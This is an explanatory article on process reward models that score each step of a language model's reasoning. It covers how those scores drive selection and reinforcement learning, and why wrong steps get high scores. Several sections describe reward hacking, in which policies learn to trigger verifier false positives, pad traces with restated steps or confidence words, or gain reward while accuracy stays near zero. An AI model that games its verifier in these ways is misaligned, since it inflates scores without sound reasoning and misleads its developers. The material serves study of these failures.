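# Process reward models under optimisation pressure, and how flawed reasoning enters training data

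## What is a process reward model, and how do its scores enter training?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. The idea took shape in 2022 and 2023 in work on school and competition mathematics, where an early mistake can invalidate every later step. Developers now use PRMs to pick the best of several answers, to decide which worked solutions go into a training set, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and receives a score for each. High-scoring solutions reach the user or shape the next model, and some score well only because the PRM misjudged them.

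### Traces, steps and two kinds of reward

Suppose a shop raises a price of 80 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What is the price now? A language model usually writes some working before it answers, and that written chain of steps is its *reasoning trace*. The language model itself is the *policy*, a reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the next action. Here are two traces a policy might write:

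- **Flawed trace.** (1) The rise takes the price from 80 to 100. (2) A fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%. (3) So the price is 80 again.
- **Sound trace.** (1) The rise takes the price from 80 to 100. (2) A fall of 25% leaves 75% of the price, so multiply by 0.75. (3) 100 × 0.75 = 75, so the price is 75.

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. With a trusted answer to compare against (the *ground truth*, here 75), a few lines of code can give the sound trace 1 and the flawed one 0 without anyone reading the working. The weakness of this method is that unsound working can also get the full reward. A third trace might start from the false rule that a rise and a fall of equal size always reduce the starting value by 5, compute 80 − 5 = 75, and receive a reward of 1. This is a *flawed positive*, a trace that reaches the correct answer through at least one unsound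 step.

A *process reward* scores the individual steps of a reasoning trace. Human readers can supply these scores, slowly and at some expense, and a PRM is a model trained to stand in for them. It is one kind of *verifier*, which is anything that scores or checks a trace automatically, such as an answer checker, a test suite for code or a second language model acting as judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the distinction between verifiers that matters most here. A programmatic check applies a rule, whereas a PRM predicts a verdict, which brings back the "gameability" that rule-based rewards had removed.

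The boundaries between steps are a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their policy to put each step on a new line. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that merge neighbouring steps, systems that divide a trace according to the model's confidence, and one that assigns a value to every token (a word or piece of a word).

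### What a step score means

Write q for the question and s₁, s₂, … for the steps. A PRM is then a function

rₜ = R(q, s₁, …, sₜ)

which returns a number for step t, usually between 0 and 1, given the question and everything up to and including that step. The earlier steps have to be in there, because "multiply by 0.75" is correct after a 25% cut and wrong after a 25% rise. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call a PRM discriminative if it outputs the number directly and generative if it first writes a critique of the step. The PRM that Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built in *Process Reward Models That Think* is of the generative sort: it works through a long written check of every step before it gives its verdicts.

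But what is the number supposed to estimate? There are two common answers, and Liu and colleagues keep them apart.

One target is whether the step is correct. Under that target, the second step of the flawed trace gets a 0, whatever happens afterwards. The other target is the step's value, which is how likely the trace is to reach the right answer from there. To estimate value, developers let a policy continue from the step many times and count the successes. If 4 of 16 continuations correct the mistake and end at 75, the step gets a label of 0.25. This *Monte Carlo label* is appealing because it needs only the final answers, so no human has to read the steps. The two targets can differ because a policy may recover from a wrong step or fail to finish the algebra that follows a correct one. Each kind of label also has its own errors, which the PRM then learns.

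Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, then labelled every step from that point on as incorrect. Their PRM therefore estimates whether all the steps *so far* are correct, and "So the price is 80 again" counts as wrong even though it follows from the line before. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, so their PRM never learned from later steps. They also had a "neutral" label for steps that are true but do not advance the solution. They counted neutral as positive when scoring traces, so a step that contributes nothing can score as well as one that advances the solution.

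### From step scores to a trace score

To compare whole traces, developers need to combine each trace's step scores into one, a process called *aggregation*. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. Other systems use the lowest or last score, and reinforcement learning often uses the sum.

Now give the two price traces some scores. The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is extreme.

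| Aggregation rule | Flawed trace (0.97, 0.90, 0.92) | Sound trace (0.97, 0.88, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Product | 0.803 | 0.768 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Last score | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Every rule ranks the flawed trace first. The sound trace could not come out ahead under any other rule in which a higher step score never lowers the total, because the flawed trace scores at least as high at every step. The problem is that the verifier gave 0.90 to the wrong step "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%". A wrong step that the verifier accepts or rates highly is called a *false positive*.

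Real PRMs make mistakes of this sort. Lightman and colleagues give an example from a probability problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The trace counts five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one per colour, and answers 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed the error, as a human skimming the solution might well have done.

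An isolated false positive does little damage. It becomes an *exploitable error* when the policy can learn to trigger it repeatedly, for instance if "equal and opposite changes cancel" scores well across a class of percentage problems. A policy that learns to write that line raises its score without getting better at percentages, which is called *reward hacking*.

### Three routes from score to pressure

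*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly selection or training pushes traces towards higher scores. Liu and colleagues group the uses of reward models by stage (answering, building data and training), and the pressure works differently at each stage.

In **best-of-N selection**, the policy writes N traces for one problem and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the two price traces are the samples (N = 2), the user receives the answer 80. The policy does not change, so selection can return only traces the policy already writes, though a larger N makes rare traces more likely to appear. Guided search is similar, but the PRM scores unfinished traces and the system abandons the low-scoring ones early.

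Developers can use PRM scores to filter training data. They sample traces in bulk, discard those with low scores and fine-tune a model on the rest. Training data written by models and selected by automatic verifiers is called *synthetic supervision*. If the PRM gives a flawed trace a high score, the trace stays in the dataset even after the PRM is no longer used. A student model trained on the flawed price trace gets it as an ordinary worked example, with no score to suggest doubt. Some pipelines also check answers against the ground truth. PROF, which Liu and colleagues describe, keeps traces with right answers only if their PRM scores are high, and traces with wrong answers only if their scores are low.

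**Reward in reinforcement learning.** Training uses the score to update the policy directly, over many rounds. Each update makes the policy more likely to produce traces like those that scored well, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Of the three routes, only this one can lead the policy to write things it would hardly ever have written before.

### How reinforcement learning uses the score

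Most reinforcement learning for language models is *policy-gradient* training. The policy gives every possible next token a probability, and a trace is a series of tokens drawn from those probabilities. Once the traces have rewards, the training algorithm makes tokens from traces that scored above a baseline more probable and tokens from traces that scored below it less probable. The baseline is needed because a reward of 0.8 means little if every trace earns 0.8. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*.

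An older algorithm, PPO, learns the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which computes the baseline without a second network. For each question, the policy generates a group of traces, 64 in that work. To score each trace relative to the others in its group, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the trace's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

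The division can magnify small differences in reward. If the two price traces form a group and the products from the table are their rewards, the flawed trace scores 0.803 and the sound one 0.768. After subtraction and division, the flawed trace has an advantage of +1 and the sound trace −1. An answer checker giving rewards of 0 and 1 would have produced advantages of the same size with the signs swapped. Within a group, a PRM that is slightly wrong can therefore influence training as strongly as an answer checker that is right. In a larger group, the size of the advantages depends on how spread out the other traces' rewards are, but small differences are still magnified whenever all the rewards are close together.

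*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step scores, which normalises all the step scores in the group together and then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. In the price traces, the false second step gets an advantage of about −0.76 and the sound second step about −1.91, so training makes both less probable but reduces the sound one faster. The identical first steps get +0.57 and −0.57, which roughly cancel.

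What stops the policy from running off after a faulty score? The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of moving away. *DeepSeekMath*, which used β = 0.04, gives the standard reason for such a term: it limits over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty has no information about which steps are true. It charges a policy for drifting towards better reasoning at the same rate as for drifting towards a trick, so it slows the exploitation of an error without removing the incentive.

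The penalty is also optional. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes it in training that covers coding, mathematics, writing and role-play. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both recipes without the penalty reward only what a rule can check. Removing it is easier to defend there than with a PRM, whose scores are easier to exploit.

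### Where the idea came from

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of outcome and process feedback on a natural-language task, the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They measured both the rate of wrong answers and the *trace error*, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one bad step (flawed positives). One policy started from a handful of examples and then trained on final-answer correctness alone. With majority voting over its samples, it got 23.5% of answers wrong and had a trace error of 19.8%. A policy trained to imitate human-written solutions had nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 22.3%, but a trace error of 11.4%.

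Reward models reduced both kinds of error. When a PRM ranked the second policy's samples, the rate of wrong answers fell to 14.1% and trace error to 3.5%. With an outcome-supervised model, which learns only from whether final answers are correct, the rates were 14.8% and 4.4%. That gap is too small to be strong evidence that the PRM is better, since the PRM's trace error ranged from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on how strictly the raters had to agree. The PRM also learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions.

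Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with far more data and harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. To find errors the PRM missed, they mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer. On 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark, the PRM picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time from up to 1,860 per problem. Liu and colleagues give 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores made almost no difference (77.6%).

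The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised model did slightly worse with more samples, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it overrated, while the PRM held steady. This is good evidence that step scores can withstand selection, at least for that PRM on that kind of problem. Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether step scores would withstand that too. They still argued that process supervision is safer, because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse instead of relying on outcomes as a proxy. That argument depends on the PRM continuing to recognise such reasoning once a policy is trained against it.

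Uesato and colleagues had a policy propose 96 candidates for each next step, used a PRM to choose one, and then trained the policy on the chosen traces. Trace error was 3.8% and final-answer error was 12.9%, with no sign of collapse. However, the optimisation pressure was modest, since the policy was trained to imitate selected samples for at most five rounds.

### Where developers use step scores now

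Step scoring has spread beyond mathematics. Zheng and colleagues cover applications in code, images, robotics and software agents. They also describe a loop in which developers generate data, train a PRM, use it to improve a policy and collect better data from the result. Steps that the PRM overrates can enter the new data as easily as good ones. Liu and colleagues describe PRMs that score the individual decisions inside a function call, and others that judge each action an agent takes. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biological laboratory protocol and cites related projects in science and medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies step scoring to models that look up documents as they reason. Its PRM checks whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved text supports it. The scores guide a search that produces preference pairs (a better and a worse continuation), and the policy then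 trains on those pairs.

PRMs have also become easier to build. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 traces labelled only by final outcome. It scores 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. That is above prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus but below o1-mini. However, ProcessBench solutions come from models that were not optimised against the PRM under test, and Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on such benchmarks may not carry over to best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

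Step scores are much less prominent in the laboratories' own accounts of their reasoning models. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron. The recurring ingredients are fine-tuning on long traces, distillation from stronger models, rewards that a program can verify, reward modelling and GRPO-style training. PRMs are not a separate item on that list, and Li and colleagues treat the choice between outcome-only training and explicit PRMs as an open dispute.

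The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that PRMs usually beat outcome models at choosing among finished solutions to multi-step problems. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear, and DeepSeek-R1 reached strong results without one. Many developers who train on step scores now combine them with an answer check. PAPO, one method in the survey, uses the PRM only to compare traces that reached the right answer. Under that rule, the flawed price trace would gain nothing from its score of 0.90, but the trace that computed 80 − 5 = 75 would still be compared.

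## Why do wrong steps get high scores in the first place?

The 0.90 score for "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" was invented, but real PRMs give wrong steps similarly high scores before any policy has trained against them. A PRM is a classifier fitted to labelled steps, so its mistakes start in the training data. Most of the labels are "correct", some labels are wrong, and some phrasings are associated with a "correct" label whether or not the step is sound. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three problems, with partial success.

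### Most labelled steps are correct

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the traces are. The percentages differ because one incorrect step makes a whole trace incorrect, while the steps before it are usually correct. For example, a trace that first goes wrong at its sixth step contributes five correct steps and one incorrect one.

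Developers usually train PRMs with cross-entropy, a loss that grades each step separately. If y is the label (1 or 0) and r is the score, the loss for one step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

When a PRM cannot distinguish the correct steps in a group from the wrong ones, the score that minimises its average loss over the group is the share of steps labelled correct. If the group resembles PRM800K as a whole, that share is 0.731, so a wrong step with no visible sign of error scores about 0.73 and passes.

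Agrawal and colleagues give accuracies for several models on PRMBench, a test of step-level errors:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Over-acceptance is common among PRMs but not universal. Qwen-PRM-7B, an open PRM from Alibaba, accepted 9,109 of about 13,100 wrong steps. ThinkPRM-7B, a generative PRM from Khalifa and colleagues, rejected about half of them. GenPRM-7B, which is also generative, made the opposite error and rejected nearly half of the correct steps.

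Imbalance is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Qwen-PRM-7B learned from a different, automatically labelled dataset. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned it on matched data, with one correct step for every wrong one. Its false-positive rate (the share of wrong steps it accepts) fell only from 69.3% to 67.3% under ordinary cross-entropy, though a short round of fine-tuning may be too little to undo a bias learned from a much larger dataset.

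### Comparing steps instead of grading them

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, has the PRM compare two candidate steps that follow the same question and the same earlier steps. If r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the price problem, one such pair would be "a fall of 25% leaves 75% of the price" and "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%", both following the line that takes the price to 100. If the PRM scores them 0.85 and 0.80, the cross-entropy loss is 0.16 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so training mostly pushes the second score towards zero. Because the two steps share much of their wording, this can also lower the correct step's score. The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, here 0.05, and falls as the gap widens.

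This suits search and reinforcement learning, where a candidate only needs to score higher than the others. However, it does not constrain the absolute level of the scores. A pair scored 0.95 and 0.90 incurs the same loss as a pair scored 0.15 and 0.10, which matters to anyone who filters training data with a fixed cut-off.

A PRM learns little from comparing a correct step with an obviously wrong one. Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's labels, then made harder ones by using a later step from the same trace as the wrong candidate at an earlier point. For example, "So the price is 75", placed right after the price reaches 100, is true and relevant, but nothing yet supports it. These *hard negatives* brought the total to roughly 220,000 pairs without new human labels. They also train the PRM to give lower scores to true statements that come early, which penalises a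 policy that can safely skip a line.

Training uses 132,000 pairs, starting with those that the PRM already separates by a wide margin and moving on to closer ones. Agrawal and colleagues discard any pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the correct one, because they consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. The discarded pairs are examples of the error that PRISM is meant to remove.

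On PRMBench, PRISM cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%. Using the contrastive loss on only 12,000 pairs reduced it to 61.1%, and using cross-entropy on the full 132,000 reduced it to 67.0%, so PRISM needed both the contrastive loss and the larger dataset. However, the share of correct steps that the PRM rejects rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because they prove that false positives limit the accuracy of best-of-N selection, while false negatives only slow its progress.

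The gain is less clear on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Its usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. On the MATH problems, PRISM located more of the errors (72.6%, up from 67.0%) but passed fewer of the sound solutions (82.0%, down from 91.1%), and F1 went from 77.2 to 77.0. By the last training stage, F1 was lower than at the start on three of the four problem sets. Results in reinforcement learning were also mixed. With PRISM as the reward instead of the original PRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) but lower on olympiad problems (4.0% against 5.0%).

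### How a corrected mistake earns a "correct" label

PRISM takes the labels as given. PRM800K's labels come from people, but many later PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the standard recipe:

1. Take a problem with a known answer, and a trace that some model wrote for it.
2. Cut the trace off after step t.
3. Have a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution N times from there. Wang and colleagues used N = 8.
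4. Compare each final answer with the known one.
5. Give step t a *soft* label, the share of continuations that got the answer right, or a *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise.

With invented counts, the flawed price trace might come out like this:

| Step | Continuations ending at 75 | Soft label | Hard label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises from 80 to 100 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
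| A fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25% | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | wrong |
| So the price is 80 again | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

In two of the continuations from the second step, the completer corrected the mistake and computed 100 × 0.75, which was enough to give the step a hard label of 1. A PRM trained on this table learns to score "a fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" as a good step.

Sampling more continuations makes the hard label worse. If each of N continuations recovers from a wrong step with probability p, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. Wang and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 but became less accurate as N grew, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgements as N grew.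 However, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

Wang and colleagues argued that the noise was tolerable, and their results gave this some support. Reinforcement learning with the resulting PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K at picking solutions to MATH problems. They attributed this partly to having four times as much data and partly to the fact that PRM800K's traces came from GPT-4, while the solutions being tested came from smaller open models.

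In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) were less satisfied with Monte Carlo labels. They compared three PRMs trained on labels from different sources. The first learned from 860,000 traces that the team labelled by Monte Carlo, the second from the same traces with each step judged by a large language model, and the third from 264,000 human-labelled samples in PRM800K.

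| Source of labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy in best-of-8 selection |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two columns rank the PRMs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to flawed positives, which are traces that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Best-of-8 selection counts these traces as successes, so tolerating bad steps doesn't lower a PRM's score, and rejecting traces that contain them may. The Best-of-8 scores span only one point, and simple majority voting (66.2%) beat all three PRMs, so that ranking is weak evidence. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger, and they widen with difficulty. The Monte Carlo PRM was the best of the three on the easy problems of GSM8K, but on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH it located 12.1% of the errors, while the PRM trained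 on human labels located 29.8%.

The weakness is clearest on flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues isolated the ones in ProcessBench, including 259 from Omni-MATH. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 1.2% of those 259, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested stricter rules, which call a step correct only if a minimum share of its continuations succeed. They tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and the PRM got worse as the threshold rose. The most lenient rule, which accepts a step after a single success, worked best. This is probably because continuations often fail on hard problems even when the step is sound, so a strict rule replaces false positives with false negatives.

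### Cleaning the labels

To address this, Zhang and colleagues used *consensus filtering*, which keeps a trace only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 traces passed the filter, and a PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. A larger run started from 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found the error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH flawed positives.

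Filtering made this PRM far better than its predecessors at finding errors in the solutions that models naturally write, but it still accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, where it is listed as Qwen-PRM-7B. Its weakest category there was "simplicity", which covers redundant and circular steps.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that whether a step is correct should not depend on who finishes the solution, but a Monte Carlo label does depend on it. A completer that is good at correcting its own errors causes wrong steps to be labelled correct, and a weak completer causes correct steps to be labelled wrong. On part of PRM800K, hard labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers did not give better labels.

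One of their examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The trace divides by 3 and then by 7, and treats the remaining 481 as prime. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the correct answer is 40, not 484 as the trace concludes. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100. The same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3 to base 10 in another trace.

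Their first remedy changes which continuations count as successes. When a continuation reaches the right answer, a judge model checks whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects step t. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the price example, both successful continuations from the second step corrected it, so the count drops from 2 of 8 to 0 of 8 and the hard label becomes 0. If one of them had instead computed 100 × 0.75 without mentioning the false line, the judge would have found no correction and the label would have stayed at 1.

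The second remedy works during training. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and let it rescore every step. If the new score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

y ← r if |r − y| > δ; otherwise y stays as it is

The procedure then trains the PRM again on the revised labels, with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in successive rounds. With δ = 0.3, a step labelled 1 that the PRM scores at 0.36 is relabelled 0.36. A wrong step correctly labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.9 is relabelled 0.9, so the procedure can also add the PRM's own mistakes to the training data.

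Xie and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that little noise remains after the first remedy, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. This is doubtful because, in their own measurements, agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer and judge they used to build the training set.

Average F1 on ProcessBench still rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the first remedy and 57.4 with both. The final score is close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from human labels, but well below that of their filtered PRM, which had over ten times as much data. In the example with 481, the false step's score fell from 88.9 to 42.6 with the first remedy and 35.8 with both. Xie and colleagues did not test the PRM in reinforcement learning. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) also treat Monte Carlo labelling as learning from noisy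 labels, and aim to reduce the computation it requires.

### Steps that look right

Some false positives are too blatant to be explained by a subtle labelling error. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2026) shows a PRM giving 0.973 to a step that sets the constraints 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No number satisfies either constraint, although the line looks like a competent setup step.

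One way to find out what a PRM responds to in such cases is to edit a trace and see whether the score changes. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question barely changed reward models' scores, while altering numbers or breaking the flow of the reasoning changed them considerably. They conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent. If so, the flawed price trace is likely to score highly, because "so the price is 80 again" follows from the false line before it.

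In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to make a larger set of edits to ProcessBench solutions. They scored each solution before and after editing with two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The first four edits in the table keep the meaning, so the score should not change. The others break the reasoning or its link to the question, so the score should fall sharply.

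| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

These means come from the appendix, and for the unrelated question they do not fit the main text. In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at about −0.8, and that Qwen largely misses it, with changes near zero. In the appendix, Qwen's average drop is the larger of the two, at 0.32 against 0.20. Both accounts could be true of Qwen, since a peak near zero plus a long tail of large drops would produce that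 mean. The Skywork accounts conflict, because with a mean of −0.20 and the appendix's standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of traces can have lost 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles mismatched questions better, but by the appendix's averages neither handles them well.

There is a smaller conflict in the results for inserted assumptions. According to a figure caption, Qwen misses them, but the table shows a mean score drop of 0.78. The main text reports that many traces receive the full penalty and others almost none, which fits the table better.

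Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. This conclusion is too strong for the Qwen model, whose scores fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the trace. It fits Skywork better, since an unfounded assumption lowered a trace's score by only 0.15. Removing the question from Qwen's input had little effect, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found. Qwen seems to compare numbers with the question when there is one, and otherwise to score the trace by itself.

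Besides fixed edits, the same work tested optimised strings of tokens and policies trained on PRM scores. The strings sharply raised the scores of flawed traces on a small Skywork PRM, but raised them little or not at all on the two larger PRMs. The policies gained reward while their accuracy stayed near zero.

Rewording barely changes PRM scores, but *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless edits affecting whole steps can change them. Its benchmark has 4,687 traces on 1,000 problems. Shihab and colleagues asked a model to plant a plausible error in half of the traces it had generated, then edited traces in ways meant to leave correctness unchanged. One edit inserts steps that only restate earlier ones ("Let me restate what we have so far"), another reorders steps that do not depend on each other, and a third adds words such as "clearly" and "by definition". Three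 annotators checked a sample of 500 edited traces and judged 3.6% of the restatements, 11.3% of the reorderings and 1.1% of the confidence edits invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed these.

The table shows the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10%. A trace's score is the mean of its step scores.

| PRM | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
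| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding steps that contribute nothing noticeably raised the scores Qwen's PRM gave to nearly half of the traces. Higher scores don't necessarily make the ranking less accurate, because sound and flawed traces could rise together, so Shihab and colleagues also measured the correlation between score and correctness. Restating steps lowered it from 0.434 to 0.345 for Qwen's PRM, and reordering steps lowered it from 0.381 to 0.229 for Math-Shepherd. Adding confidence words hardly changed it for any PRM. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly correlated with correctness to begin with (0.100).

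Tiwari and colleagues swapped clauses within a step and found almost no effect, whereas Shihab and colleagues moved whole steps and found a large effect for some PRMs. The two groups also combined step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen's lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise unless they change the scores of the original steps. The results are therefore compatible, because the wording of a step can have little effect on PRM scores while the number and order of steps still affect the total.

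Attempts to reduce PRMs' reliance on surface cues have had modest effects so far. Shihab and colleagues tried taking the lower of two scores, one from the Math-Shepherd PRM and one from a general language model acting as critic. Used as a detector, this method flagged 19% of the traces with restated steps and 34% of the reordered traces, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of honest traces.

Song and colleagues treat the problem as one of *confounding*. Let Z be a feature unrelated to correctness, such as step length or a stock phrase. Z affects how a step X reads, and if labellers favour it, Z also affects the label Y. A PRM trained on such labels partly learns to detect Z. The standard correction in causal inference, *backdoor adjustment*, scores the step under each possible value z of the feature and averages the results according to how common each value is overall:

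adjusted score = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

Suppose a step with the favoured phrase scores 0.95 and would score 0.55 without it. If 30% of all steps contain the phrase, the adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.67.

To find such features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activations. These networks break an activation down into a few active components, which are often interpretable. The researchers picked the components whose activity differed most between high-scoring wrong steps and all other steps. They then replaced the activity of those components with a range of typical values, rescored the step each time and averaged the scores.

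Using the adjusted scores to guide a search raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, without retraining the PRM or the policy. Adjusting randomly chosen components had almost no effect on scores, so the selected ones do contribute to the error. Their contribution seems small, because the scores of the targeted wrong steps fell by only about 0.04 on average. A drop of that size would lower the score for the impossible constraints from 0.973 to about 0.93.

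## How does selection turn occasional scoring errors into common ones?

When sound traces are rare, as they are on hard problems, a PRM that accepts only one in ten flawed traces can still produce a training set made up mostly of flawed traces. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy write a flawed step more often if that step earns reward.

### The sound share of accepted traces

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 traces, of which 300 are sound. A yes-or-no verifier accepts all the sound traces and 10% of the flawed ones, which is 70, so 81% of the accepted traces are sound. On harder problems, where only 50 of the 1,000 traces are sound, the same verifier accepts 50 sound traces and 95 flawed ones, and the sound share falls to 34%.

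In general, let p be the share of traces that are sound before selection (the *base rate*). Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of sound traces that the verifier accepts, and a the false-positive rate, the share of flawed traces that it accepts. Accepted sound traces make up pt of the total and accepted flawed ones (1 − p)a, so

sound share of accepted traces = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

Equivalently, selection multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by t/a, which is 10 in this example. A benchmark can measure t and a for some set of traces, but p depends on the policy and the problems, so the same PRM can be adequate for one dataset and useless for another.

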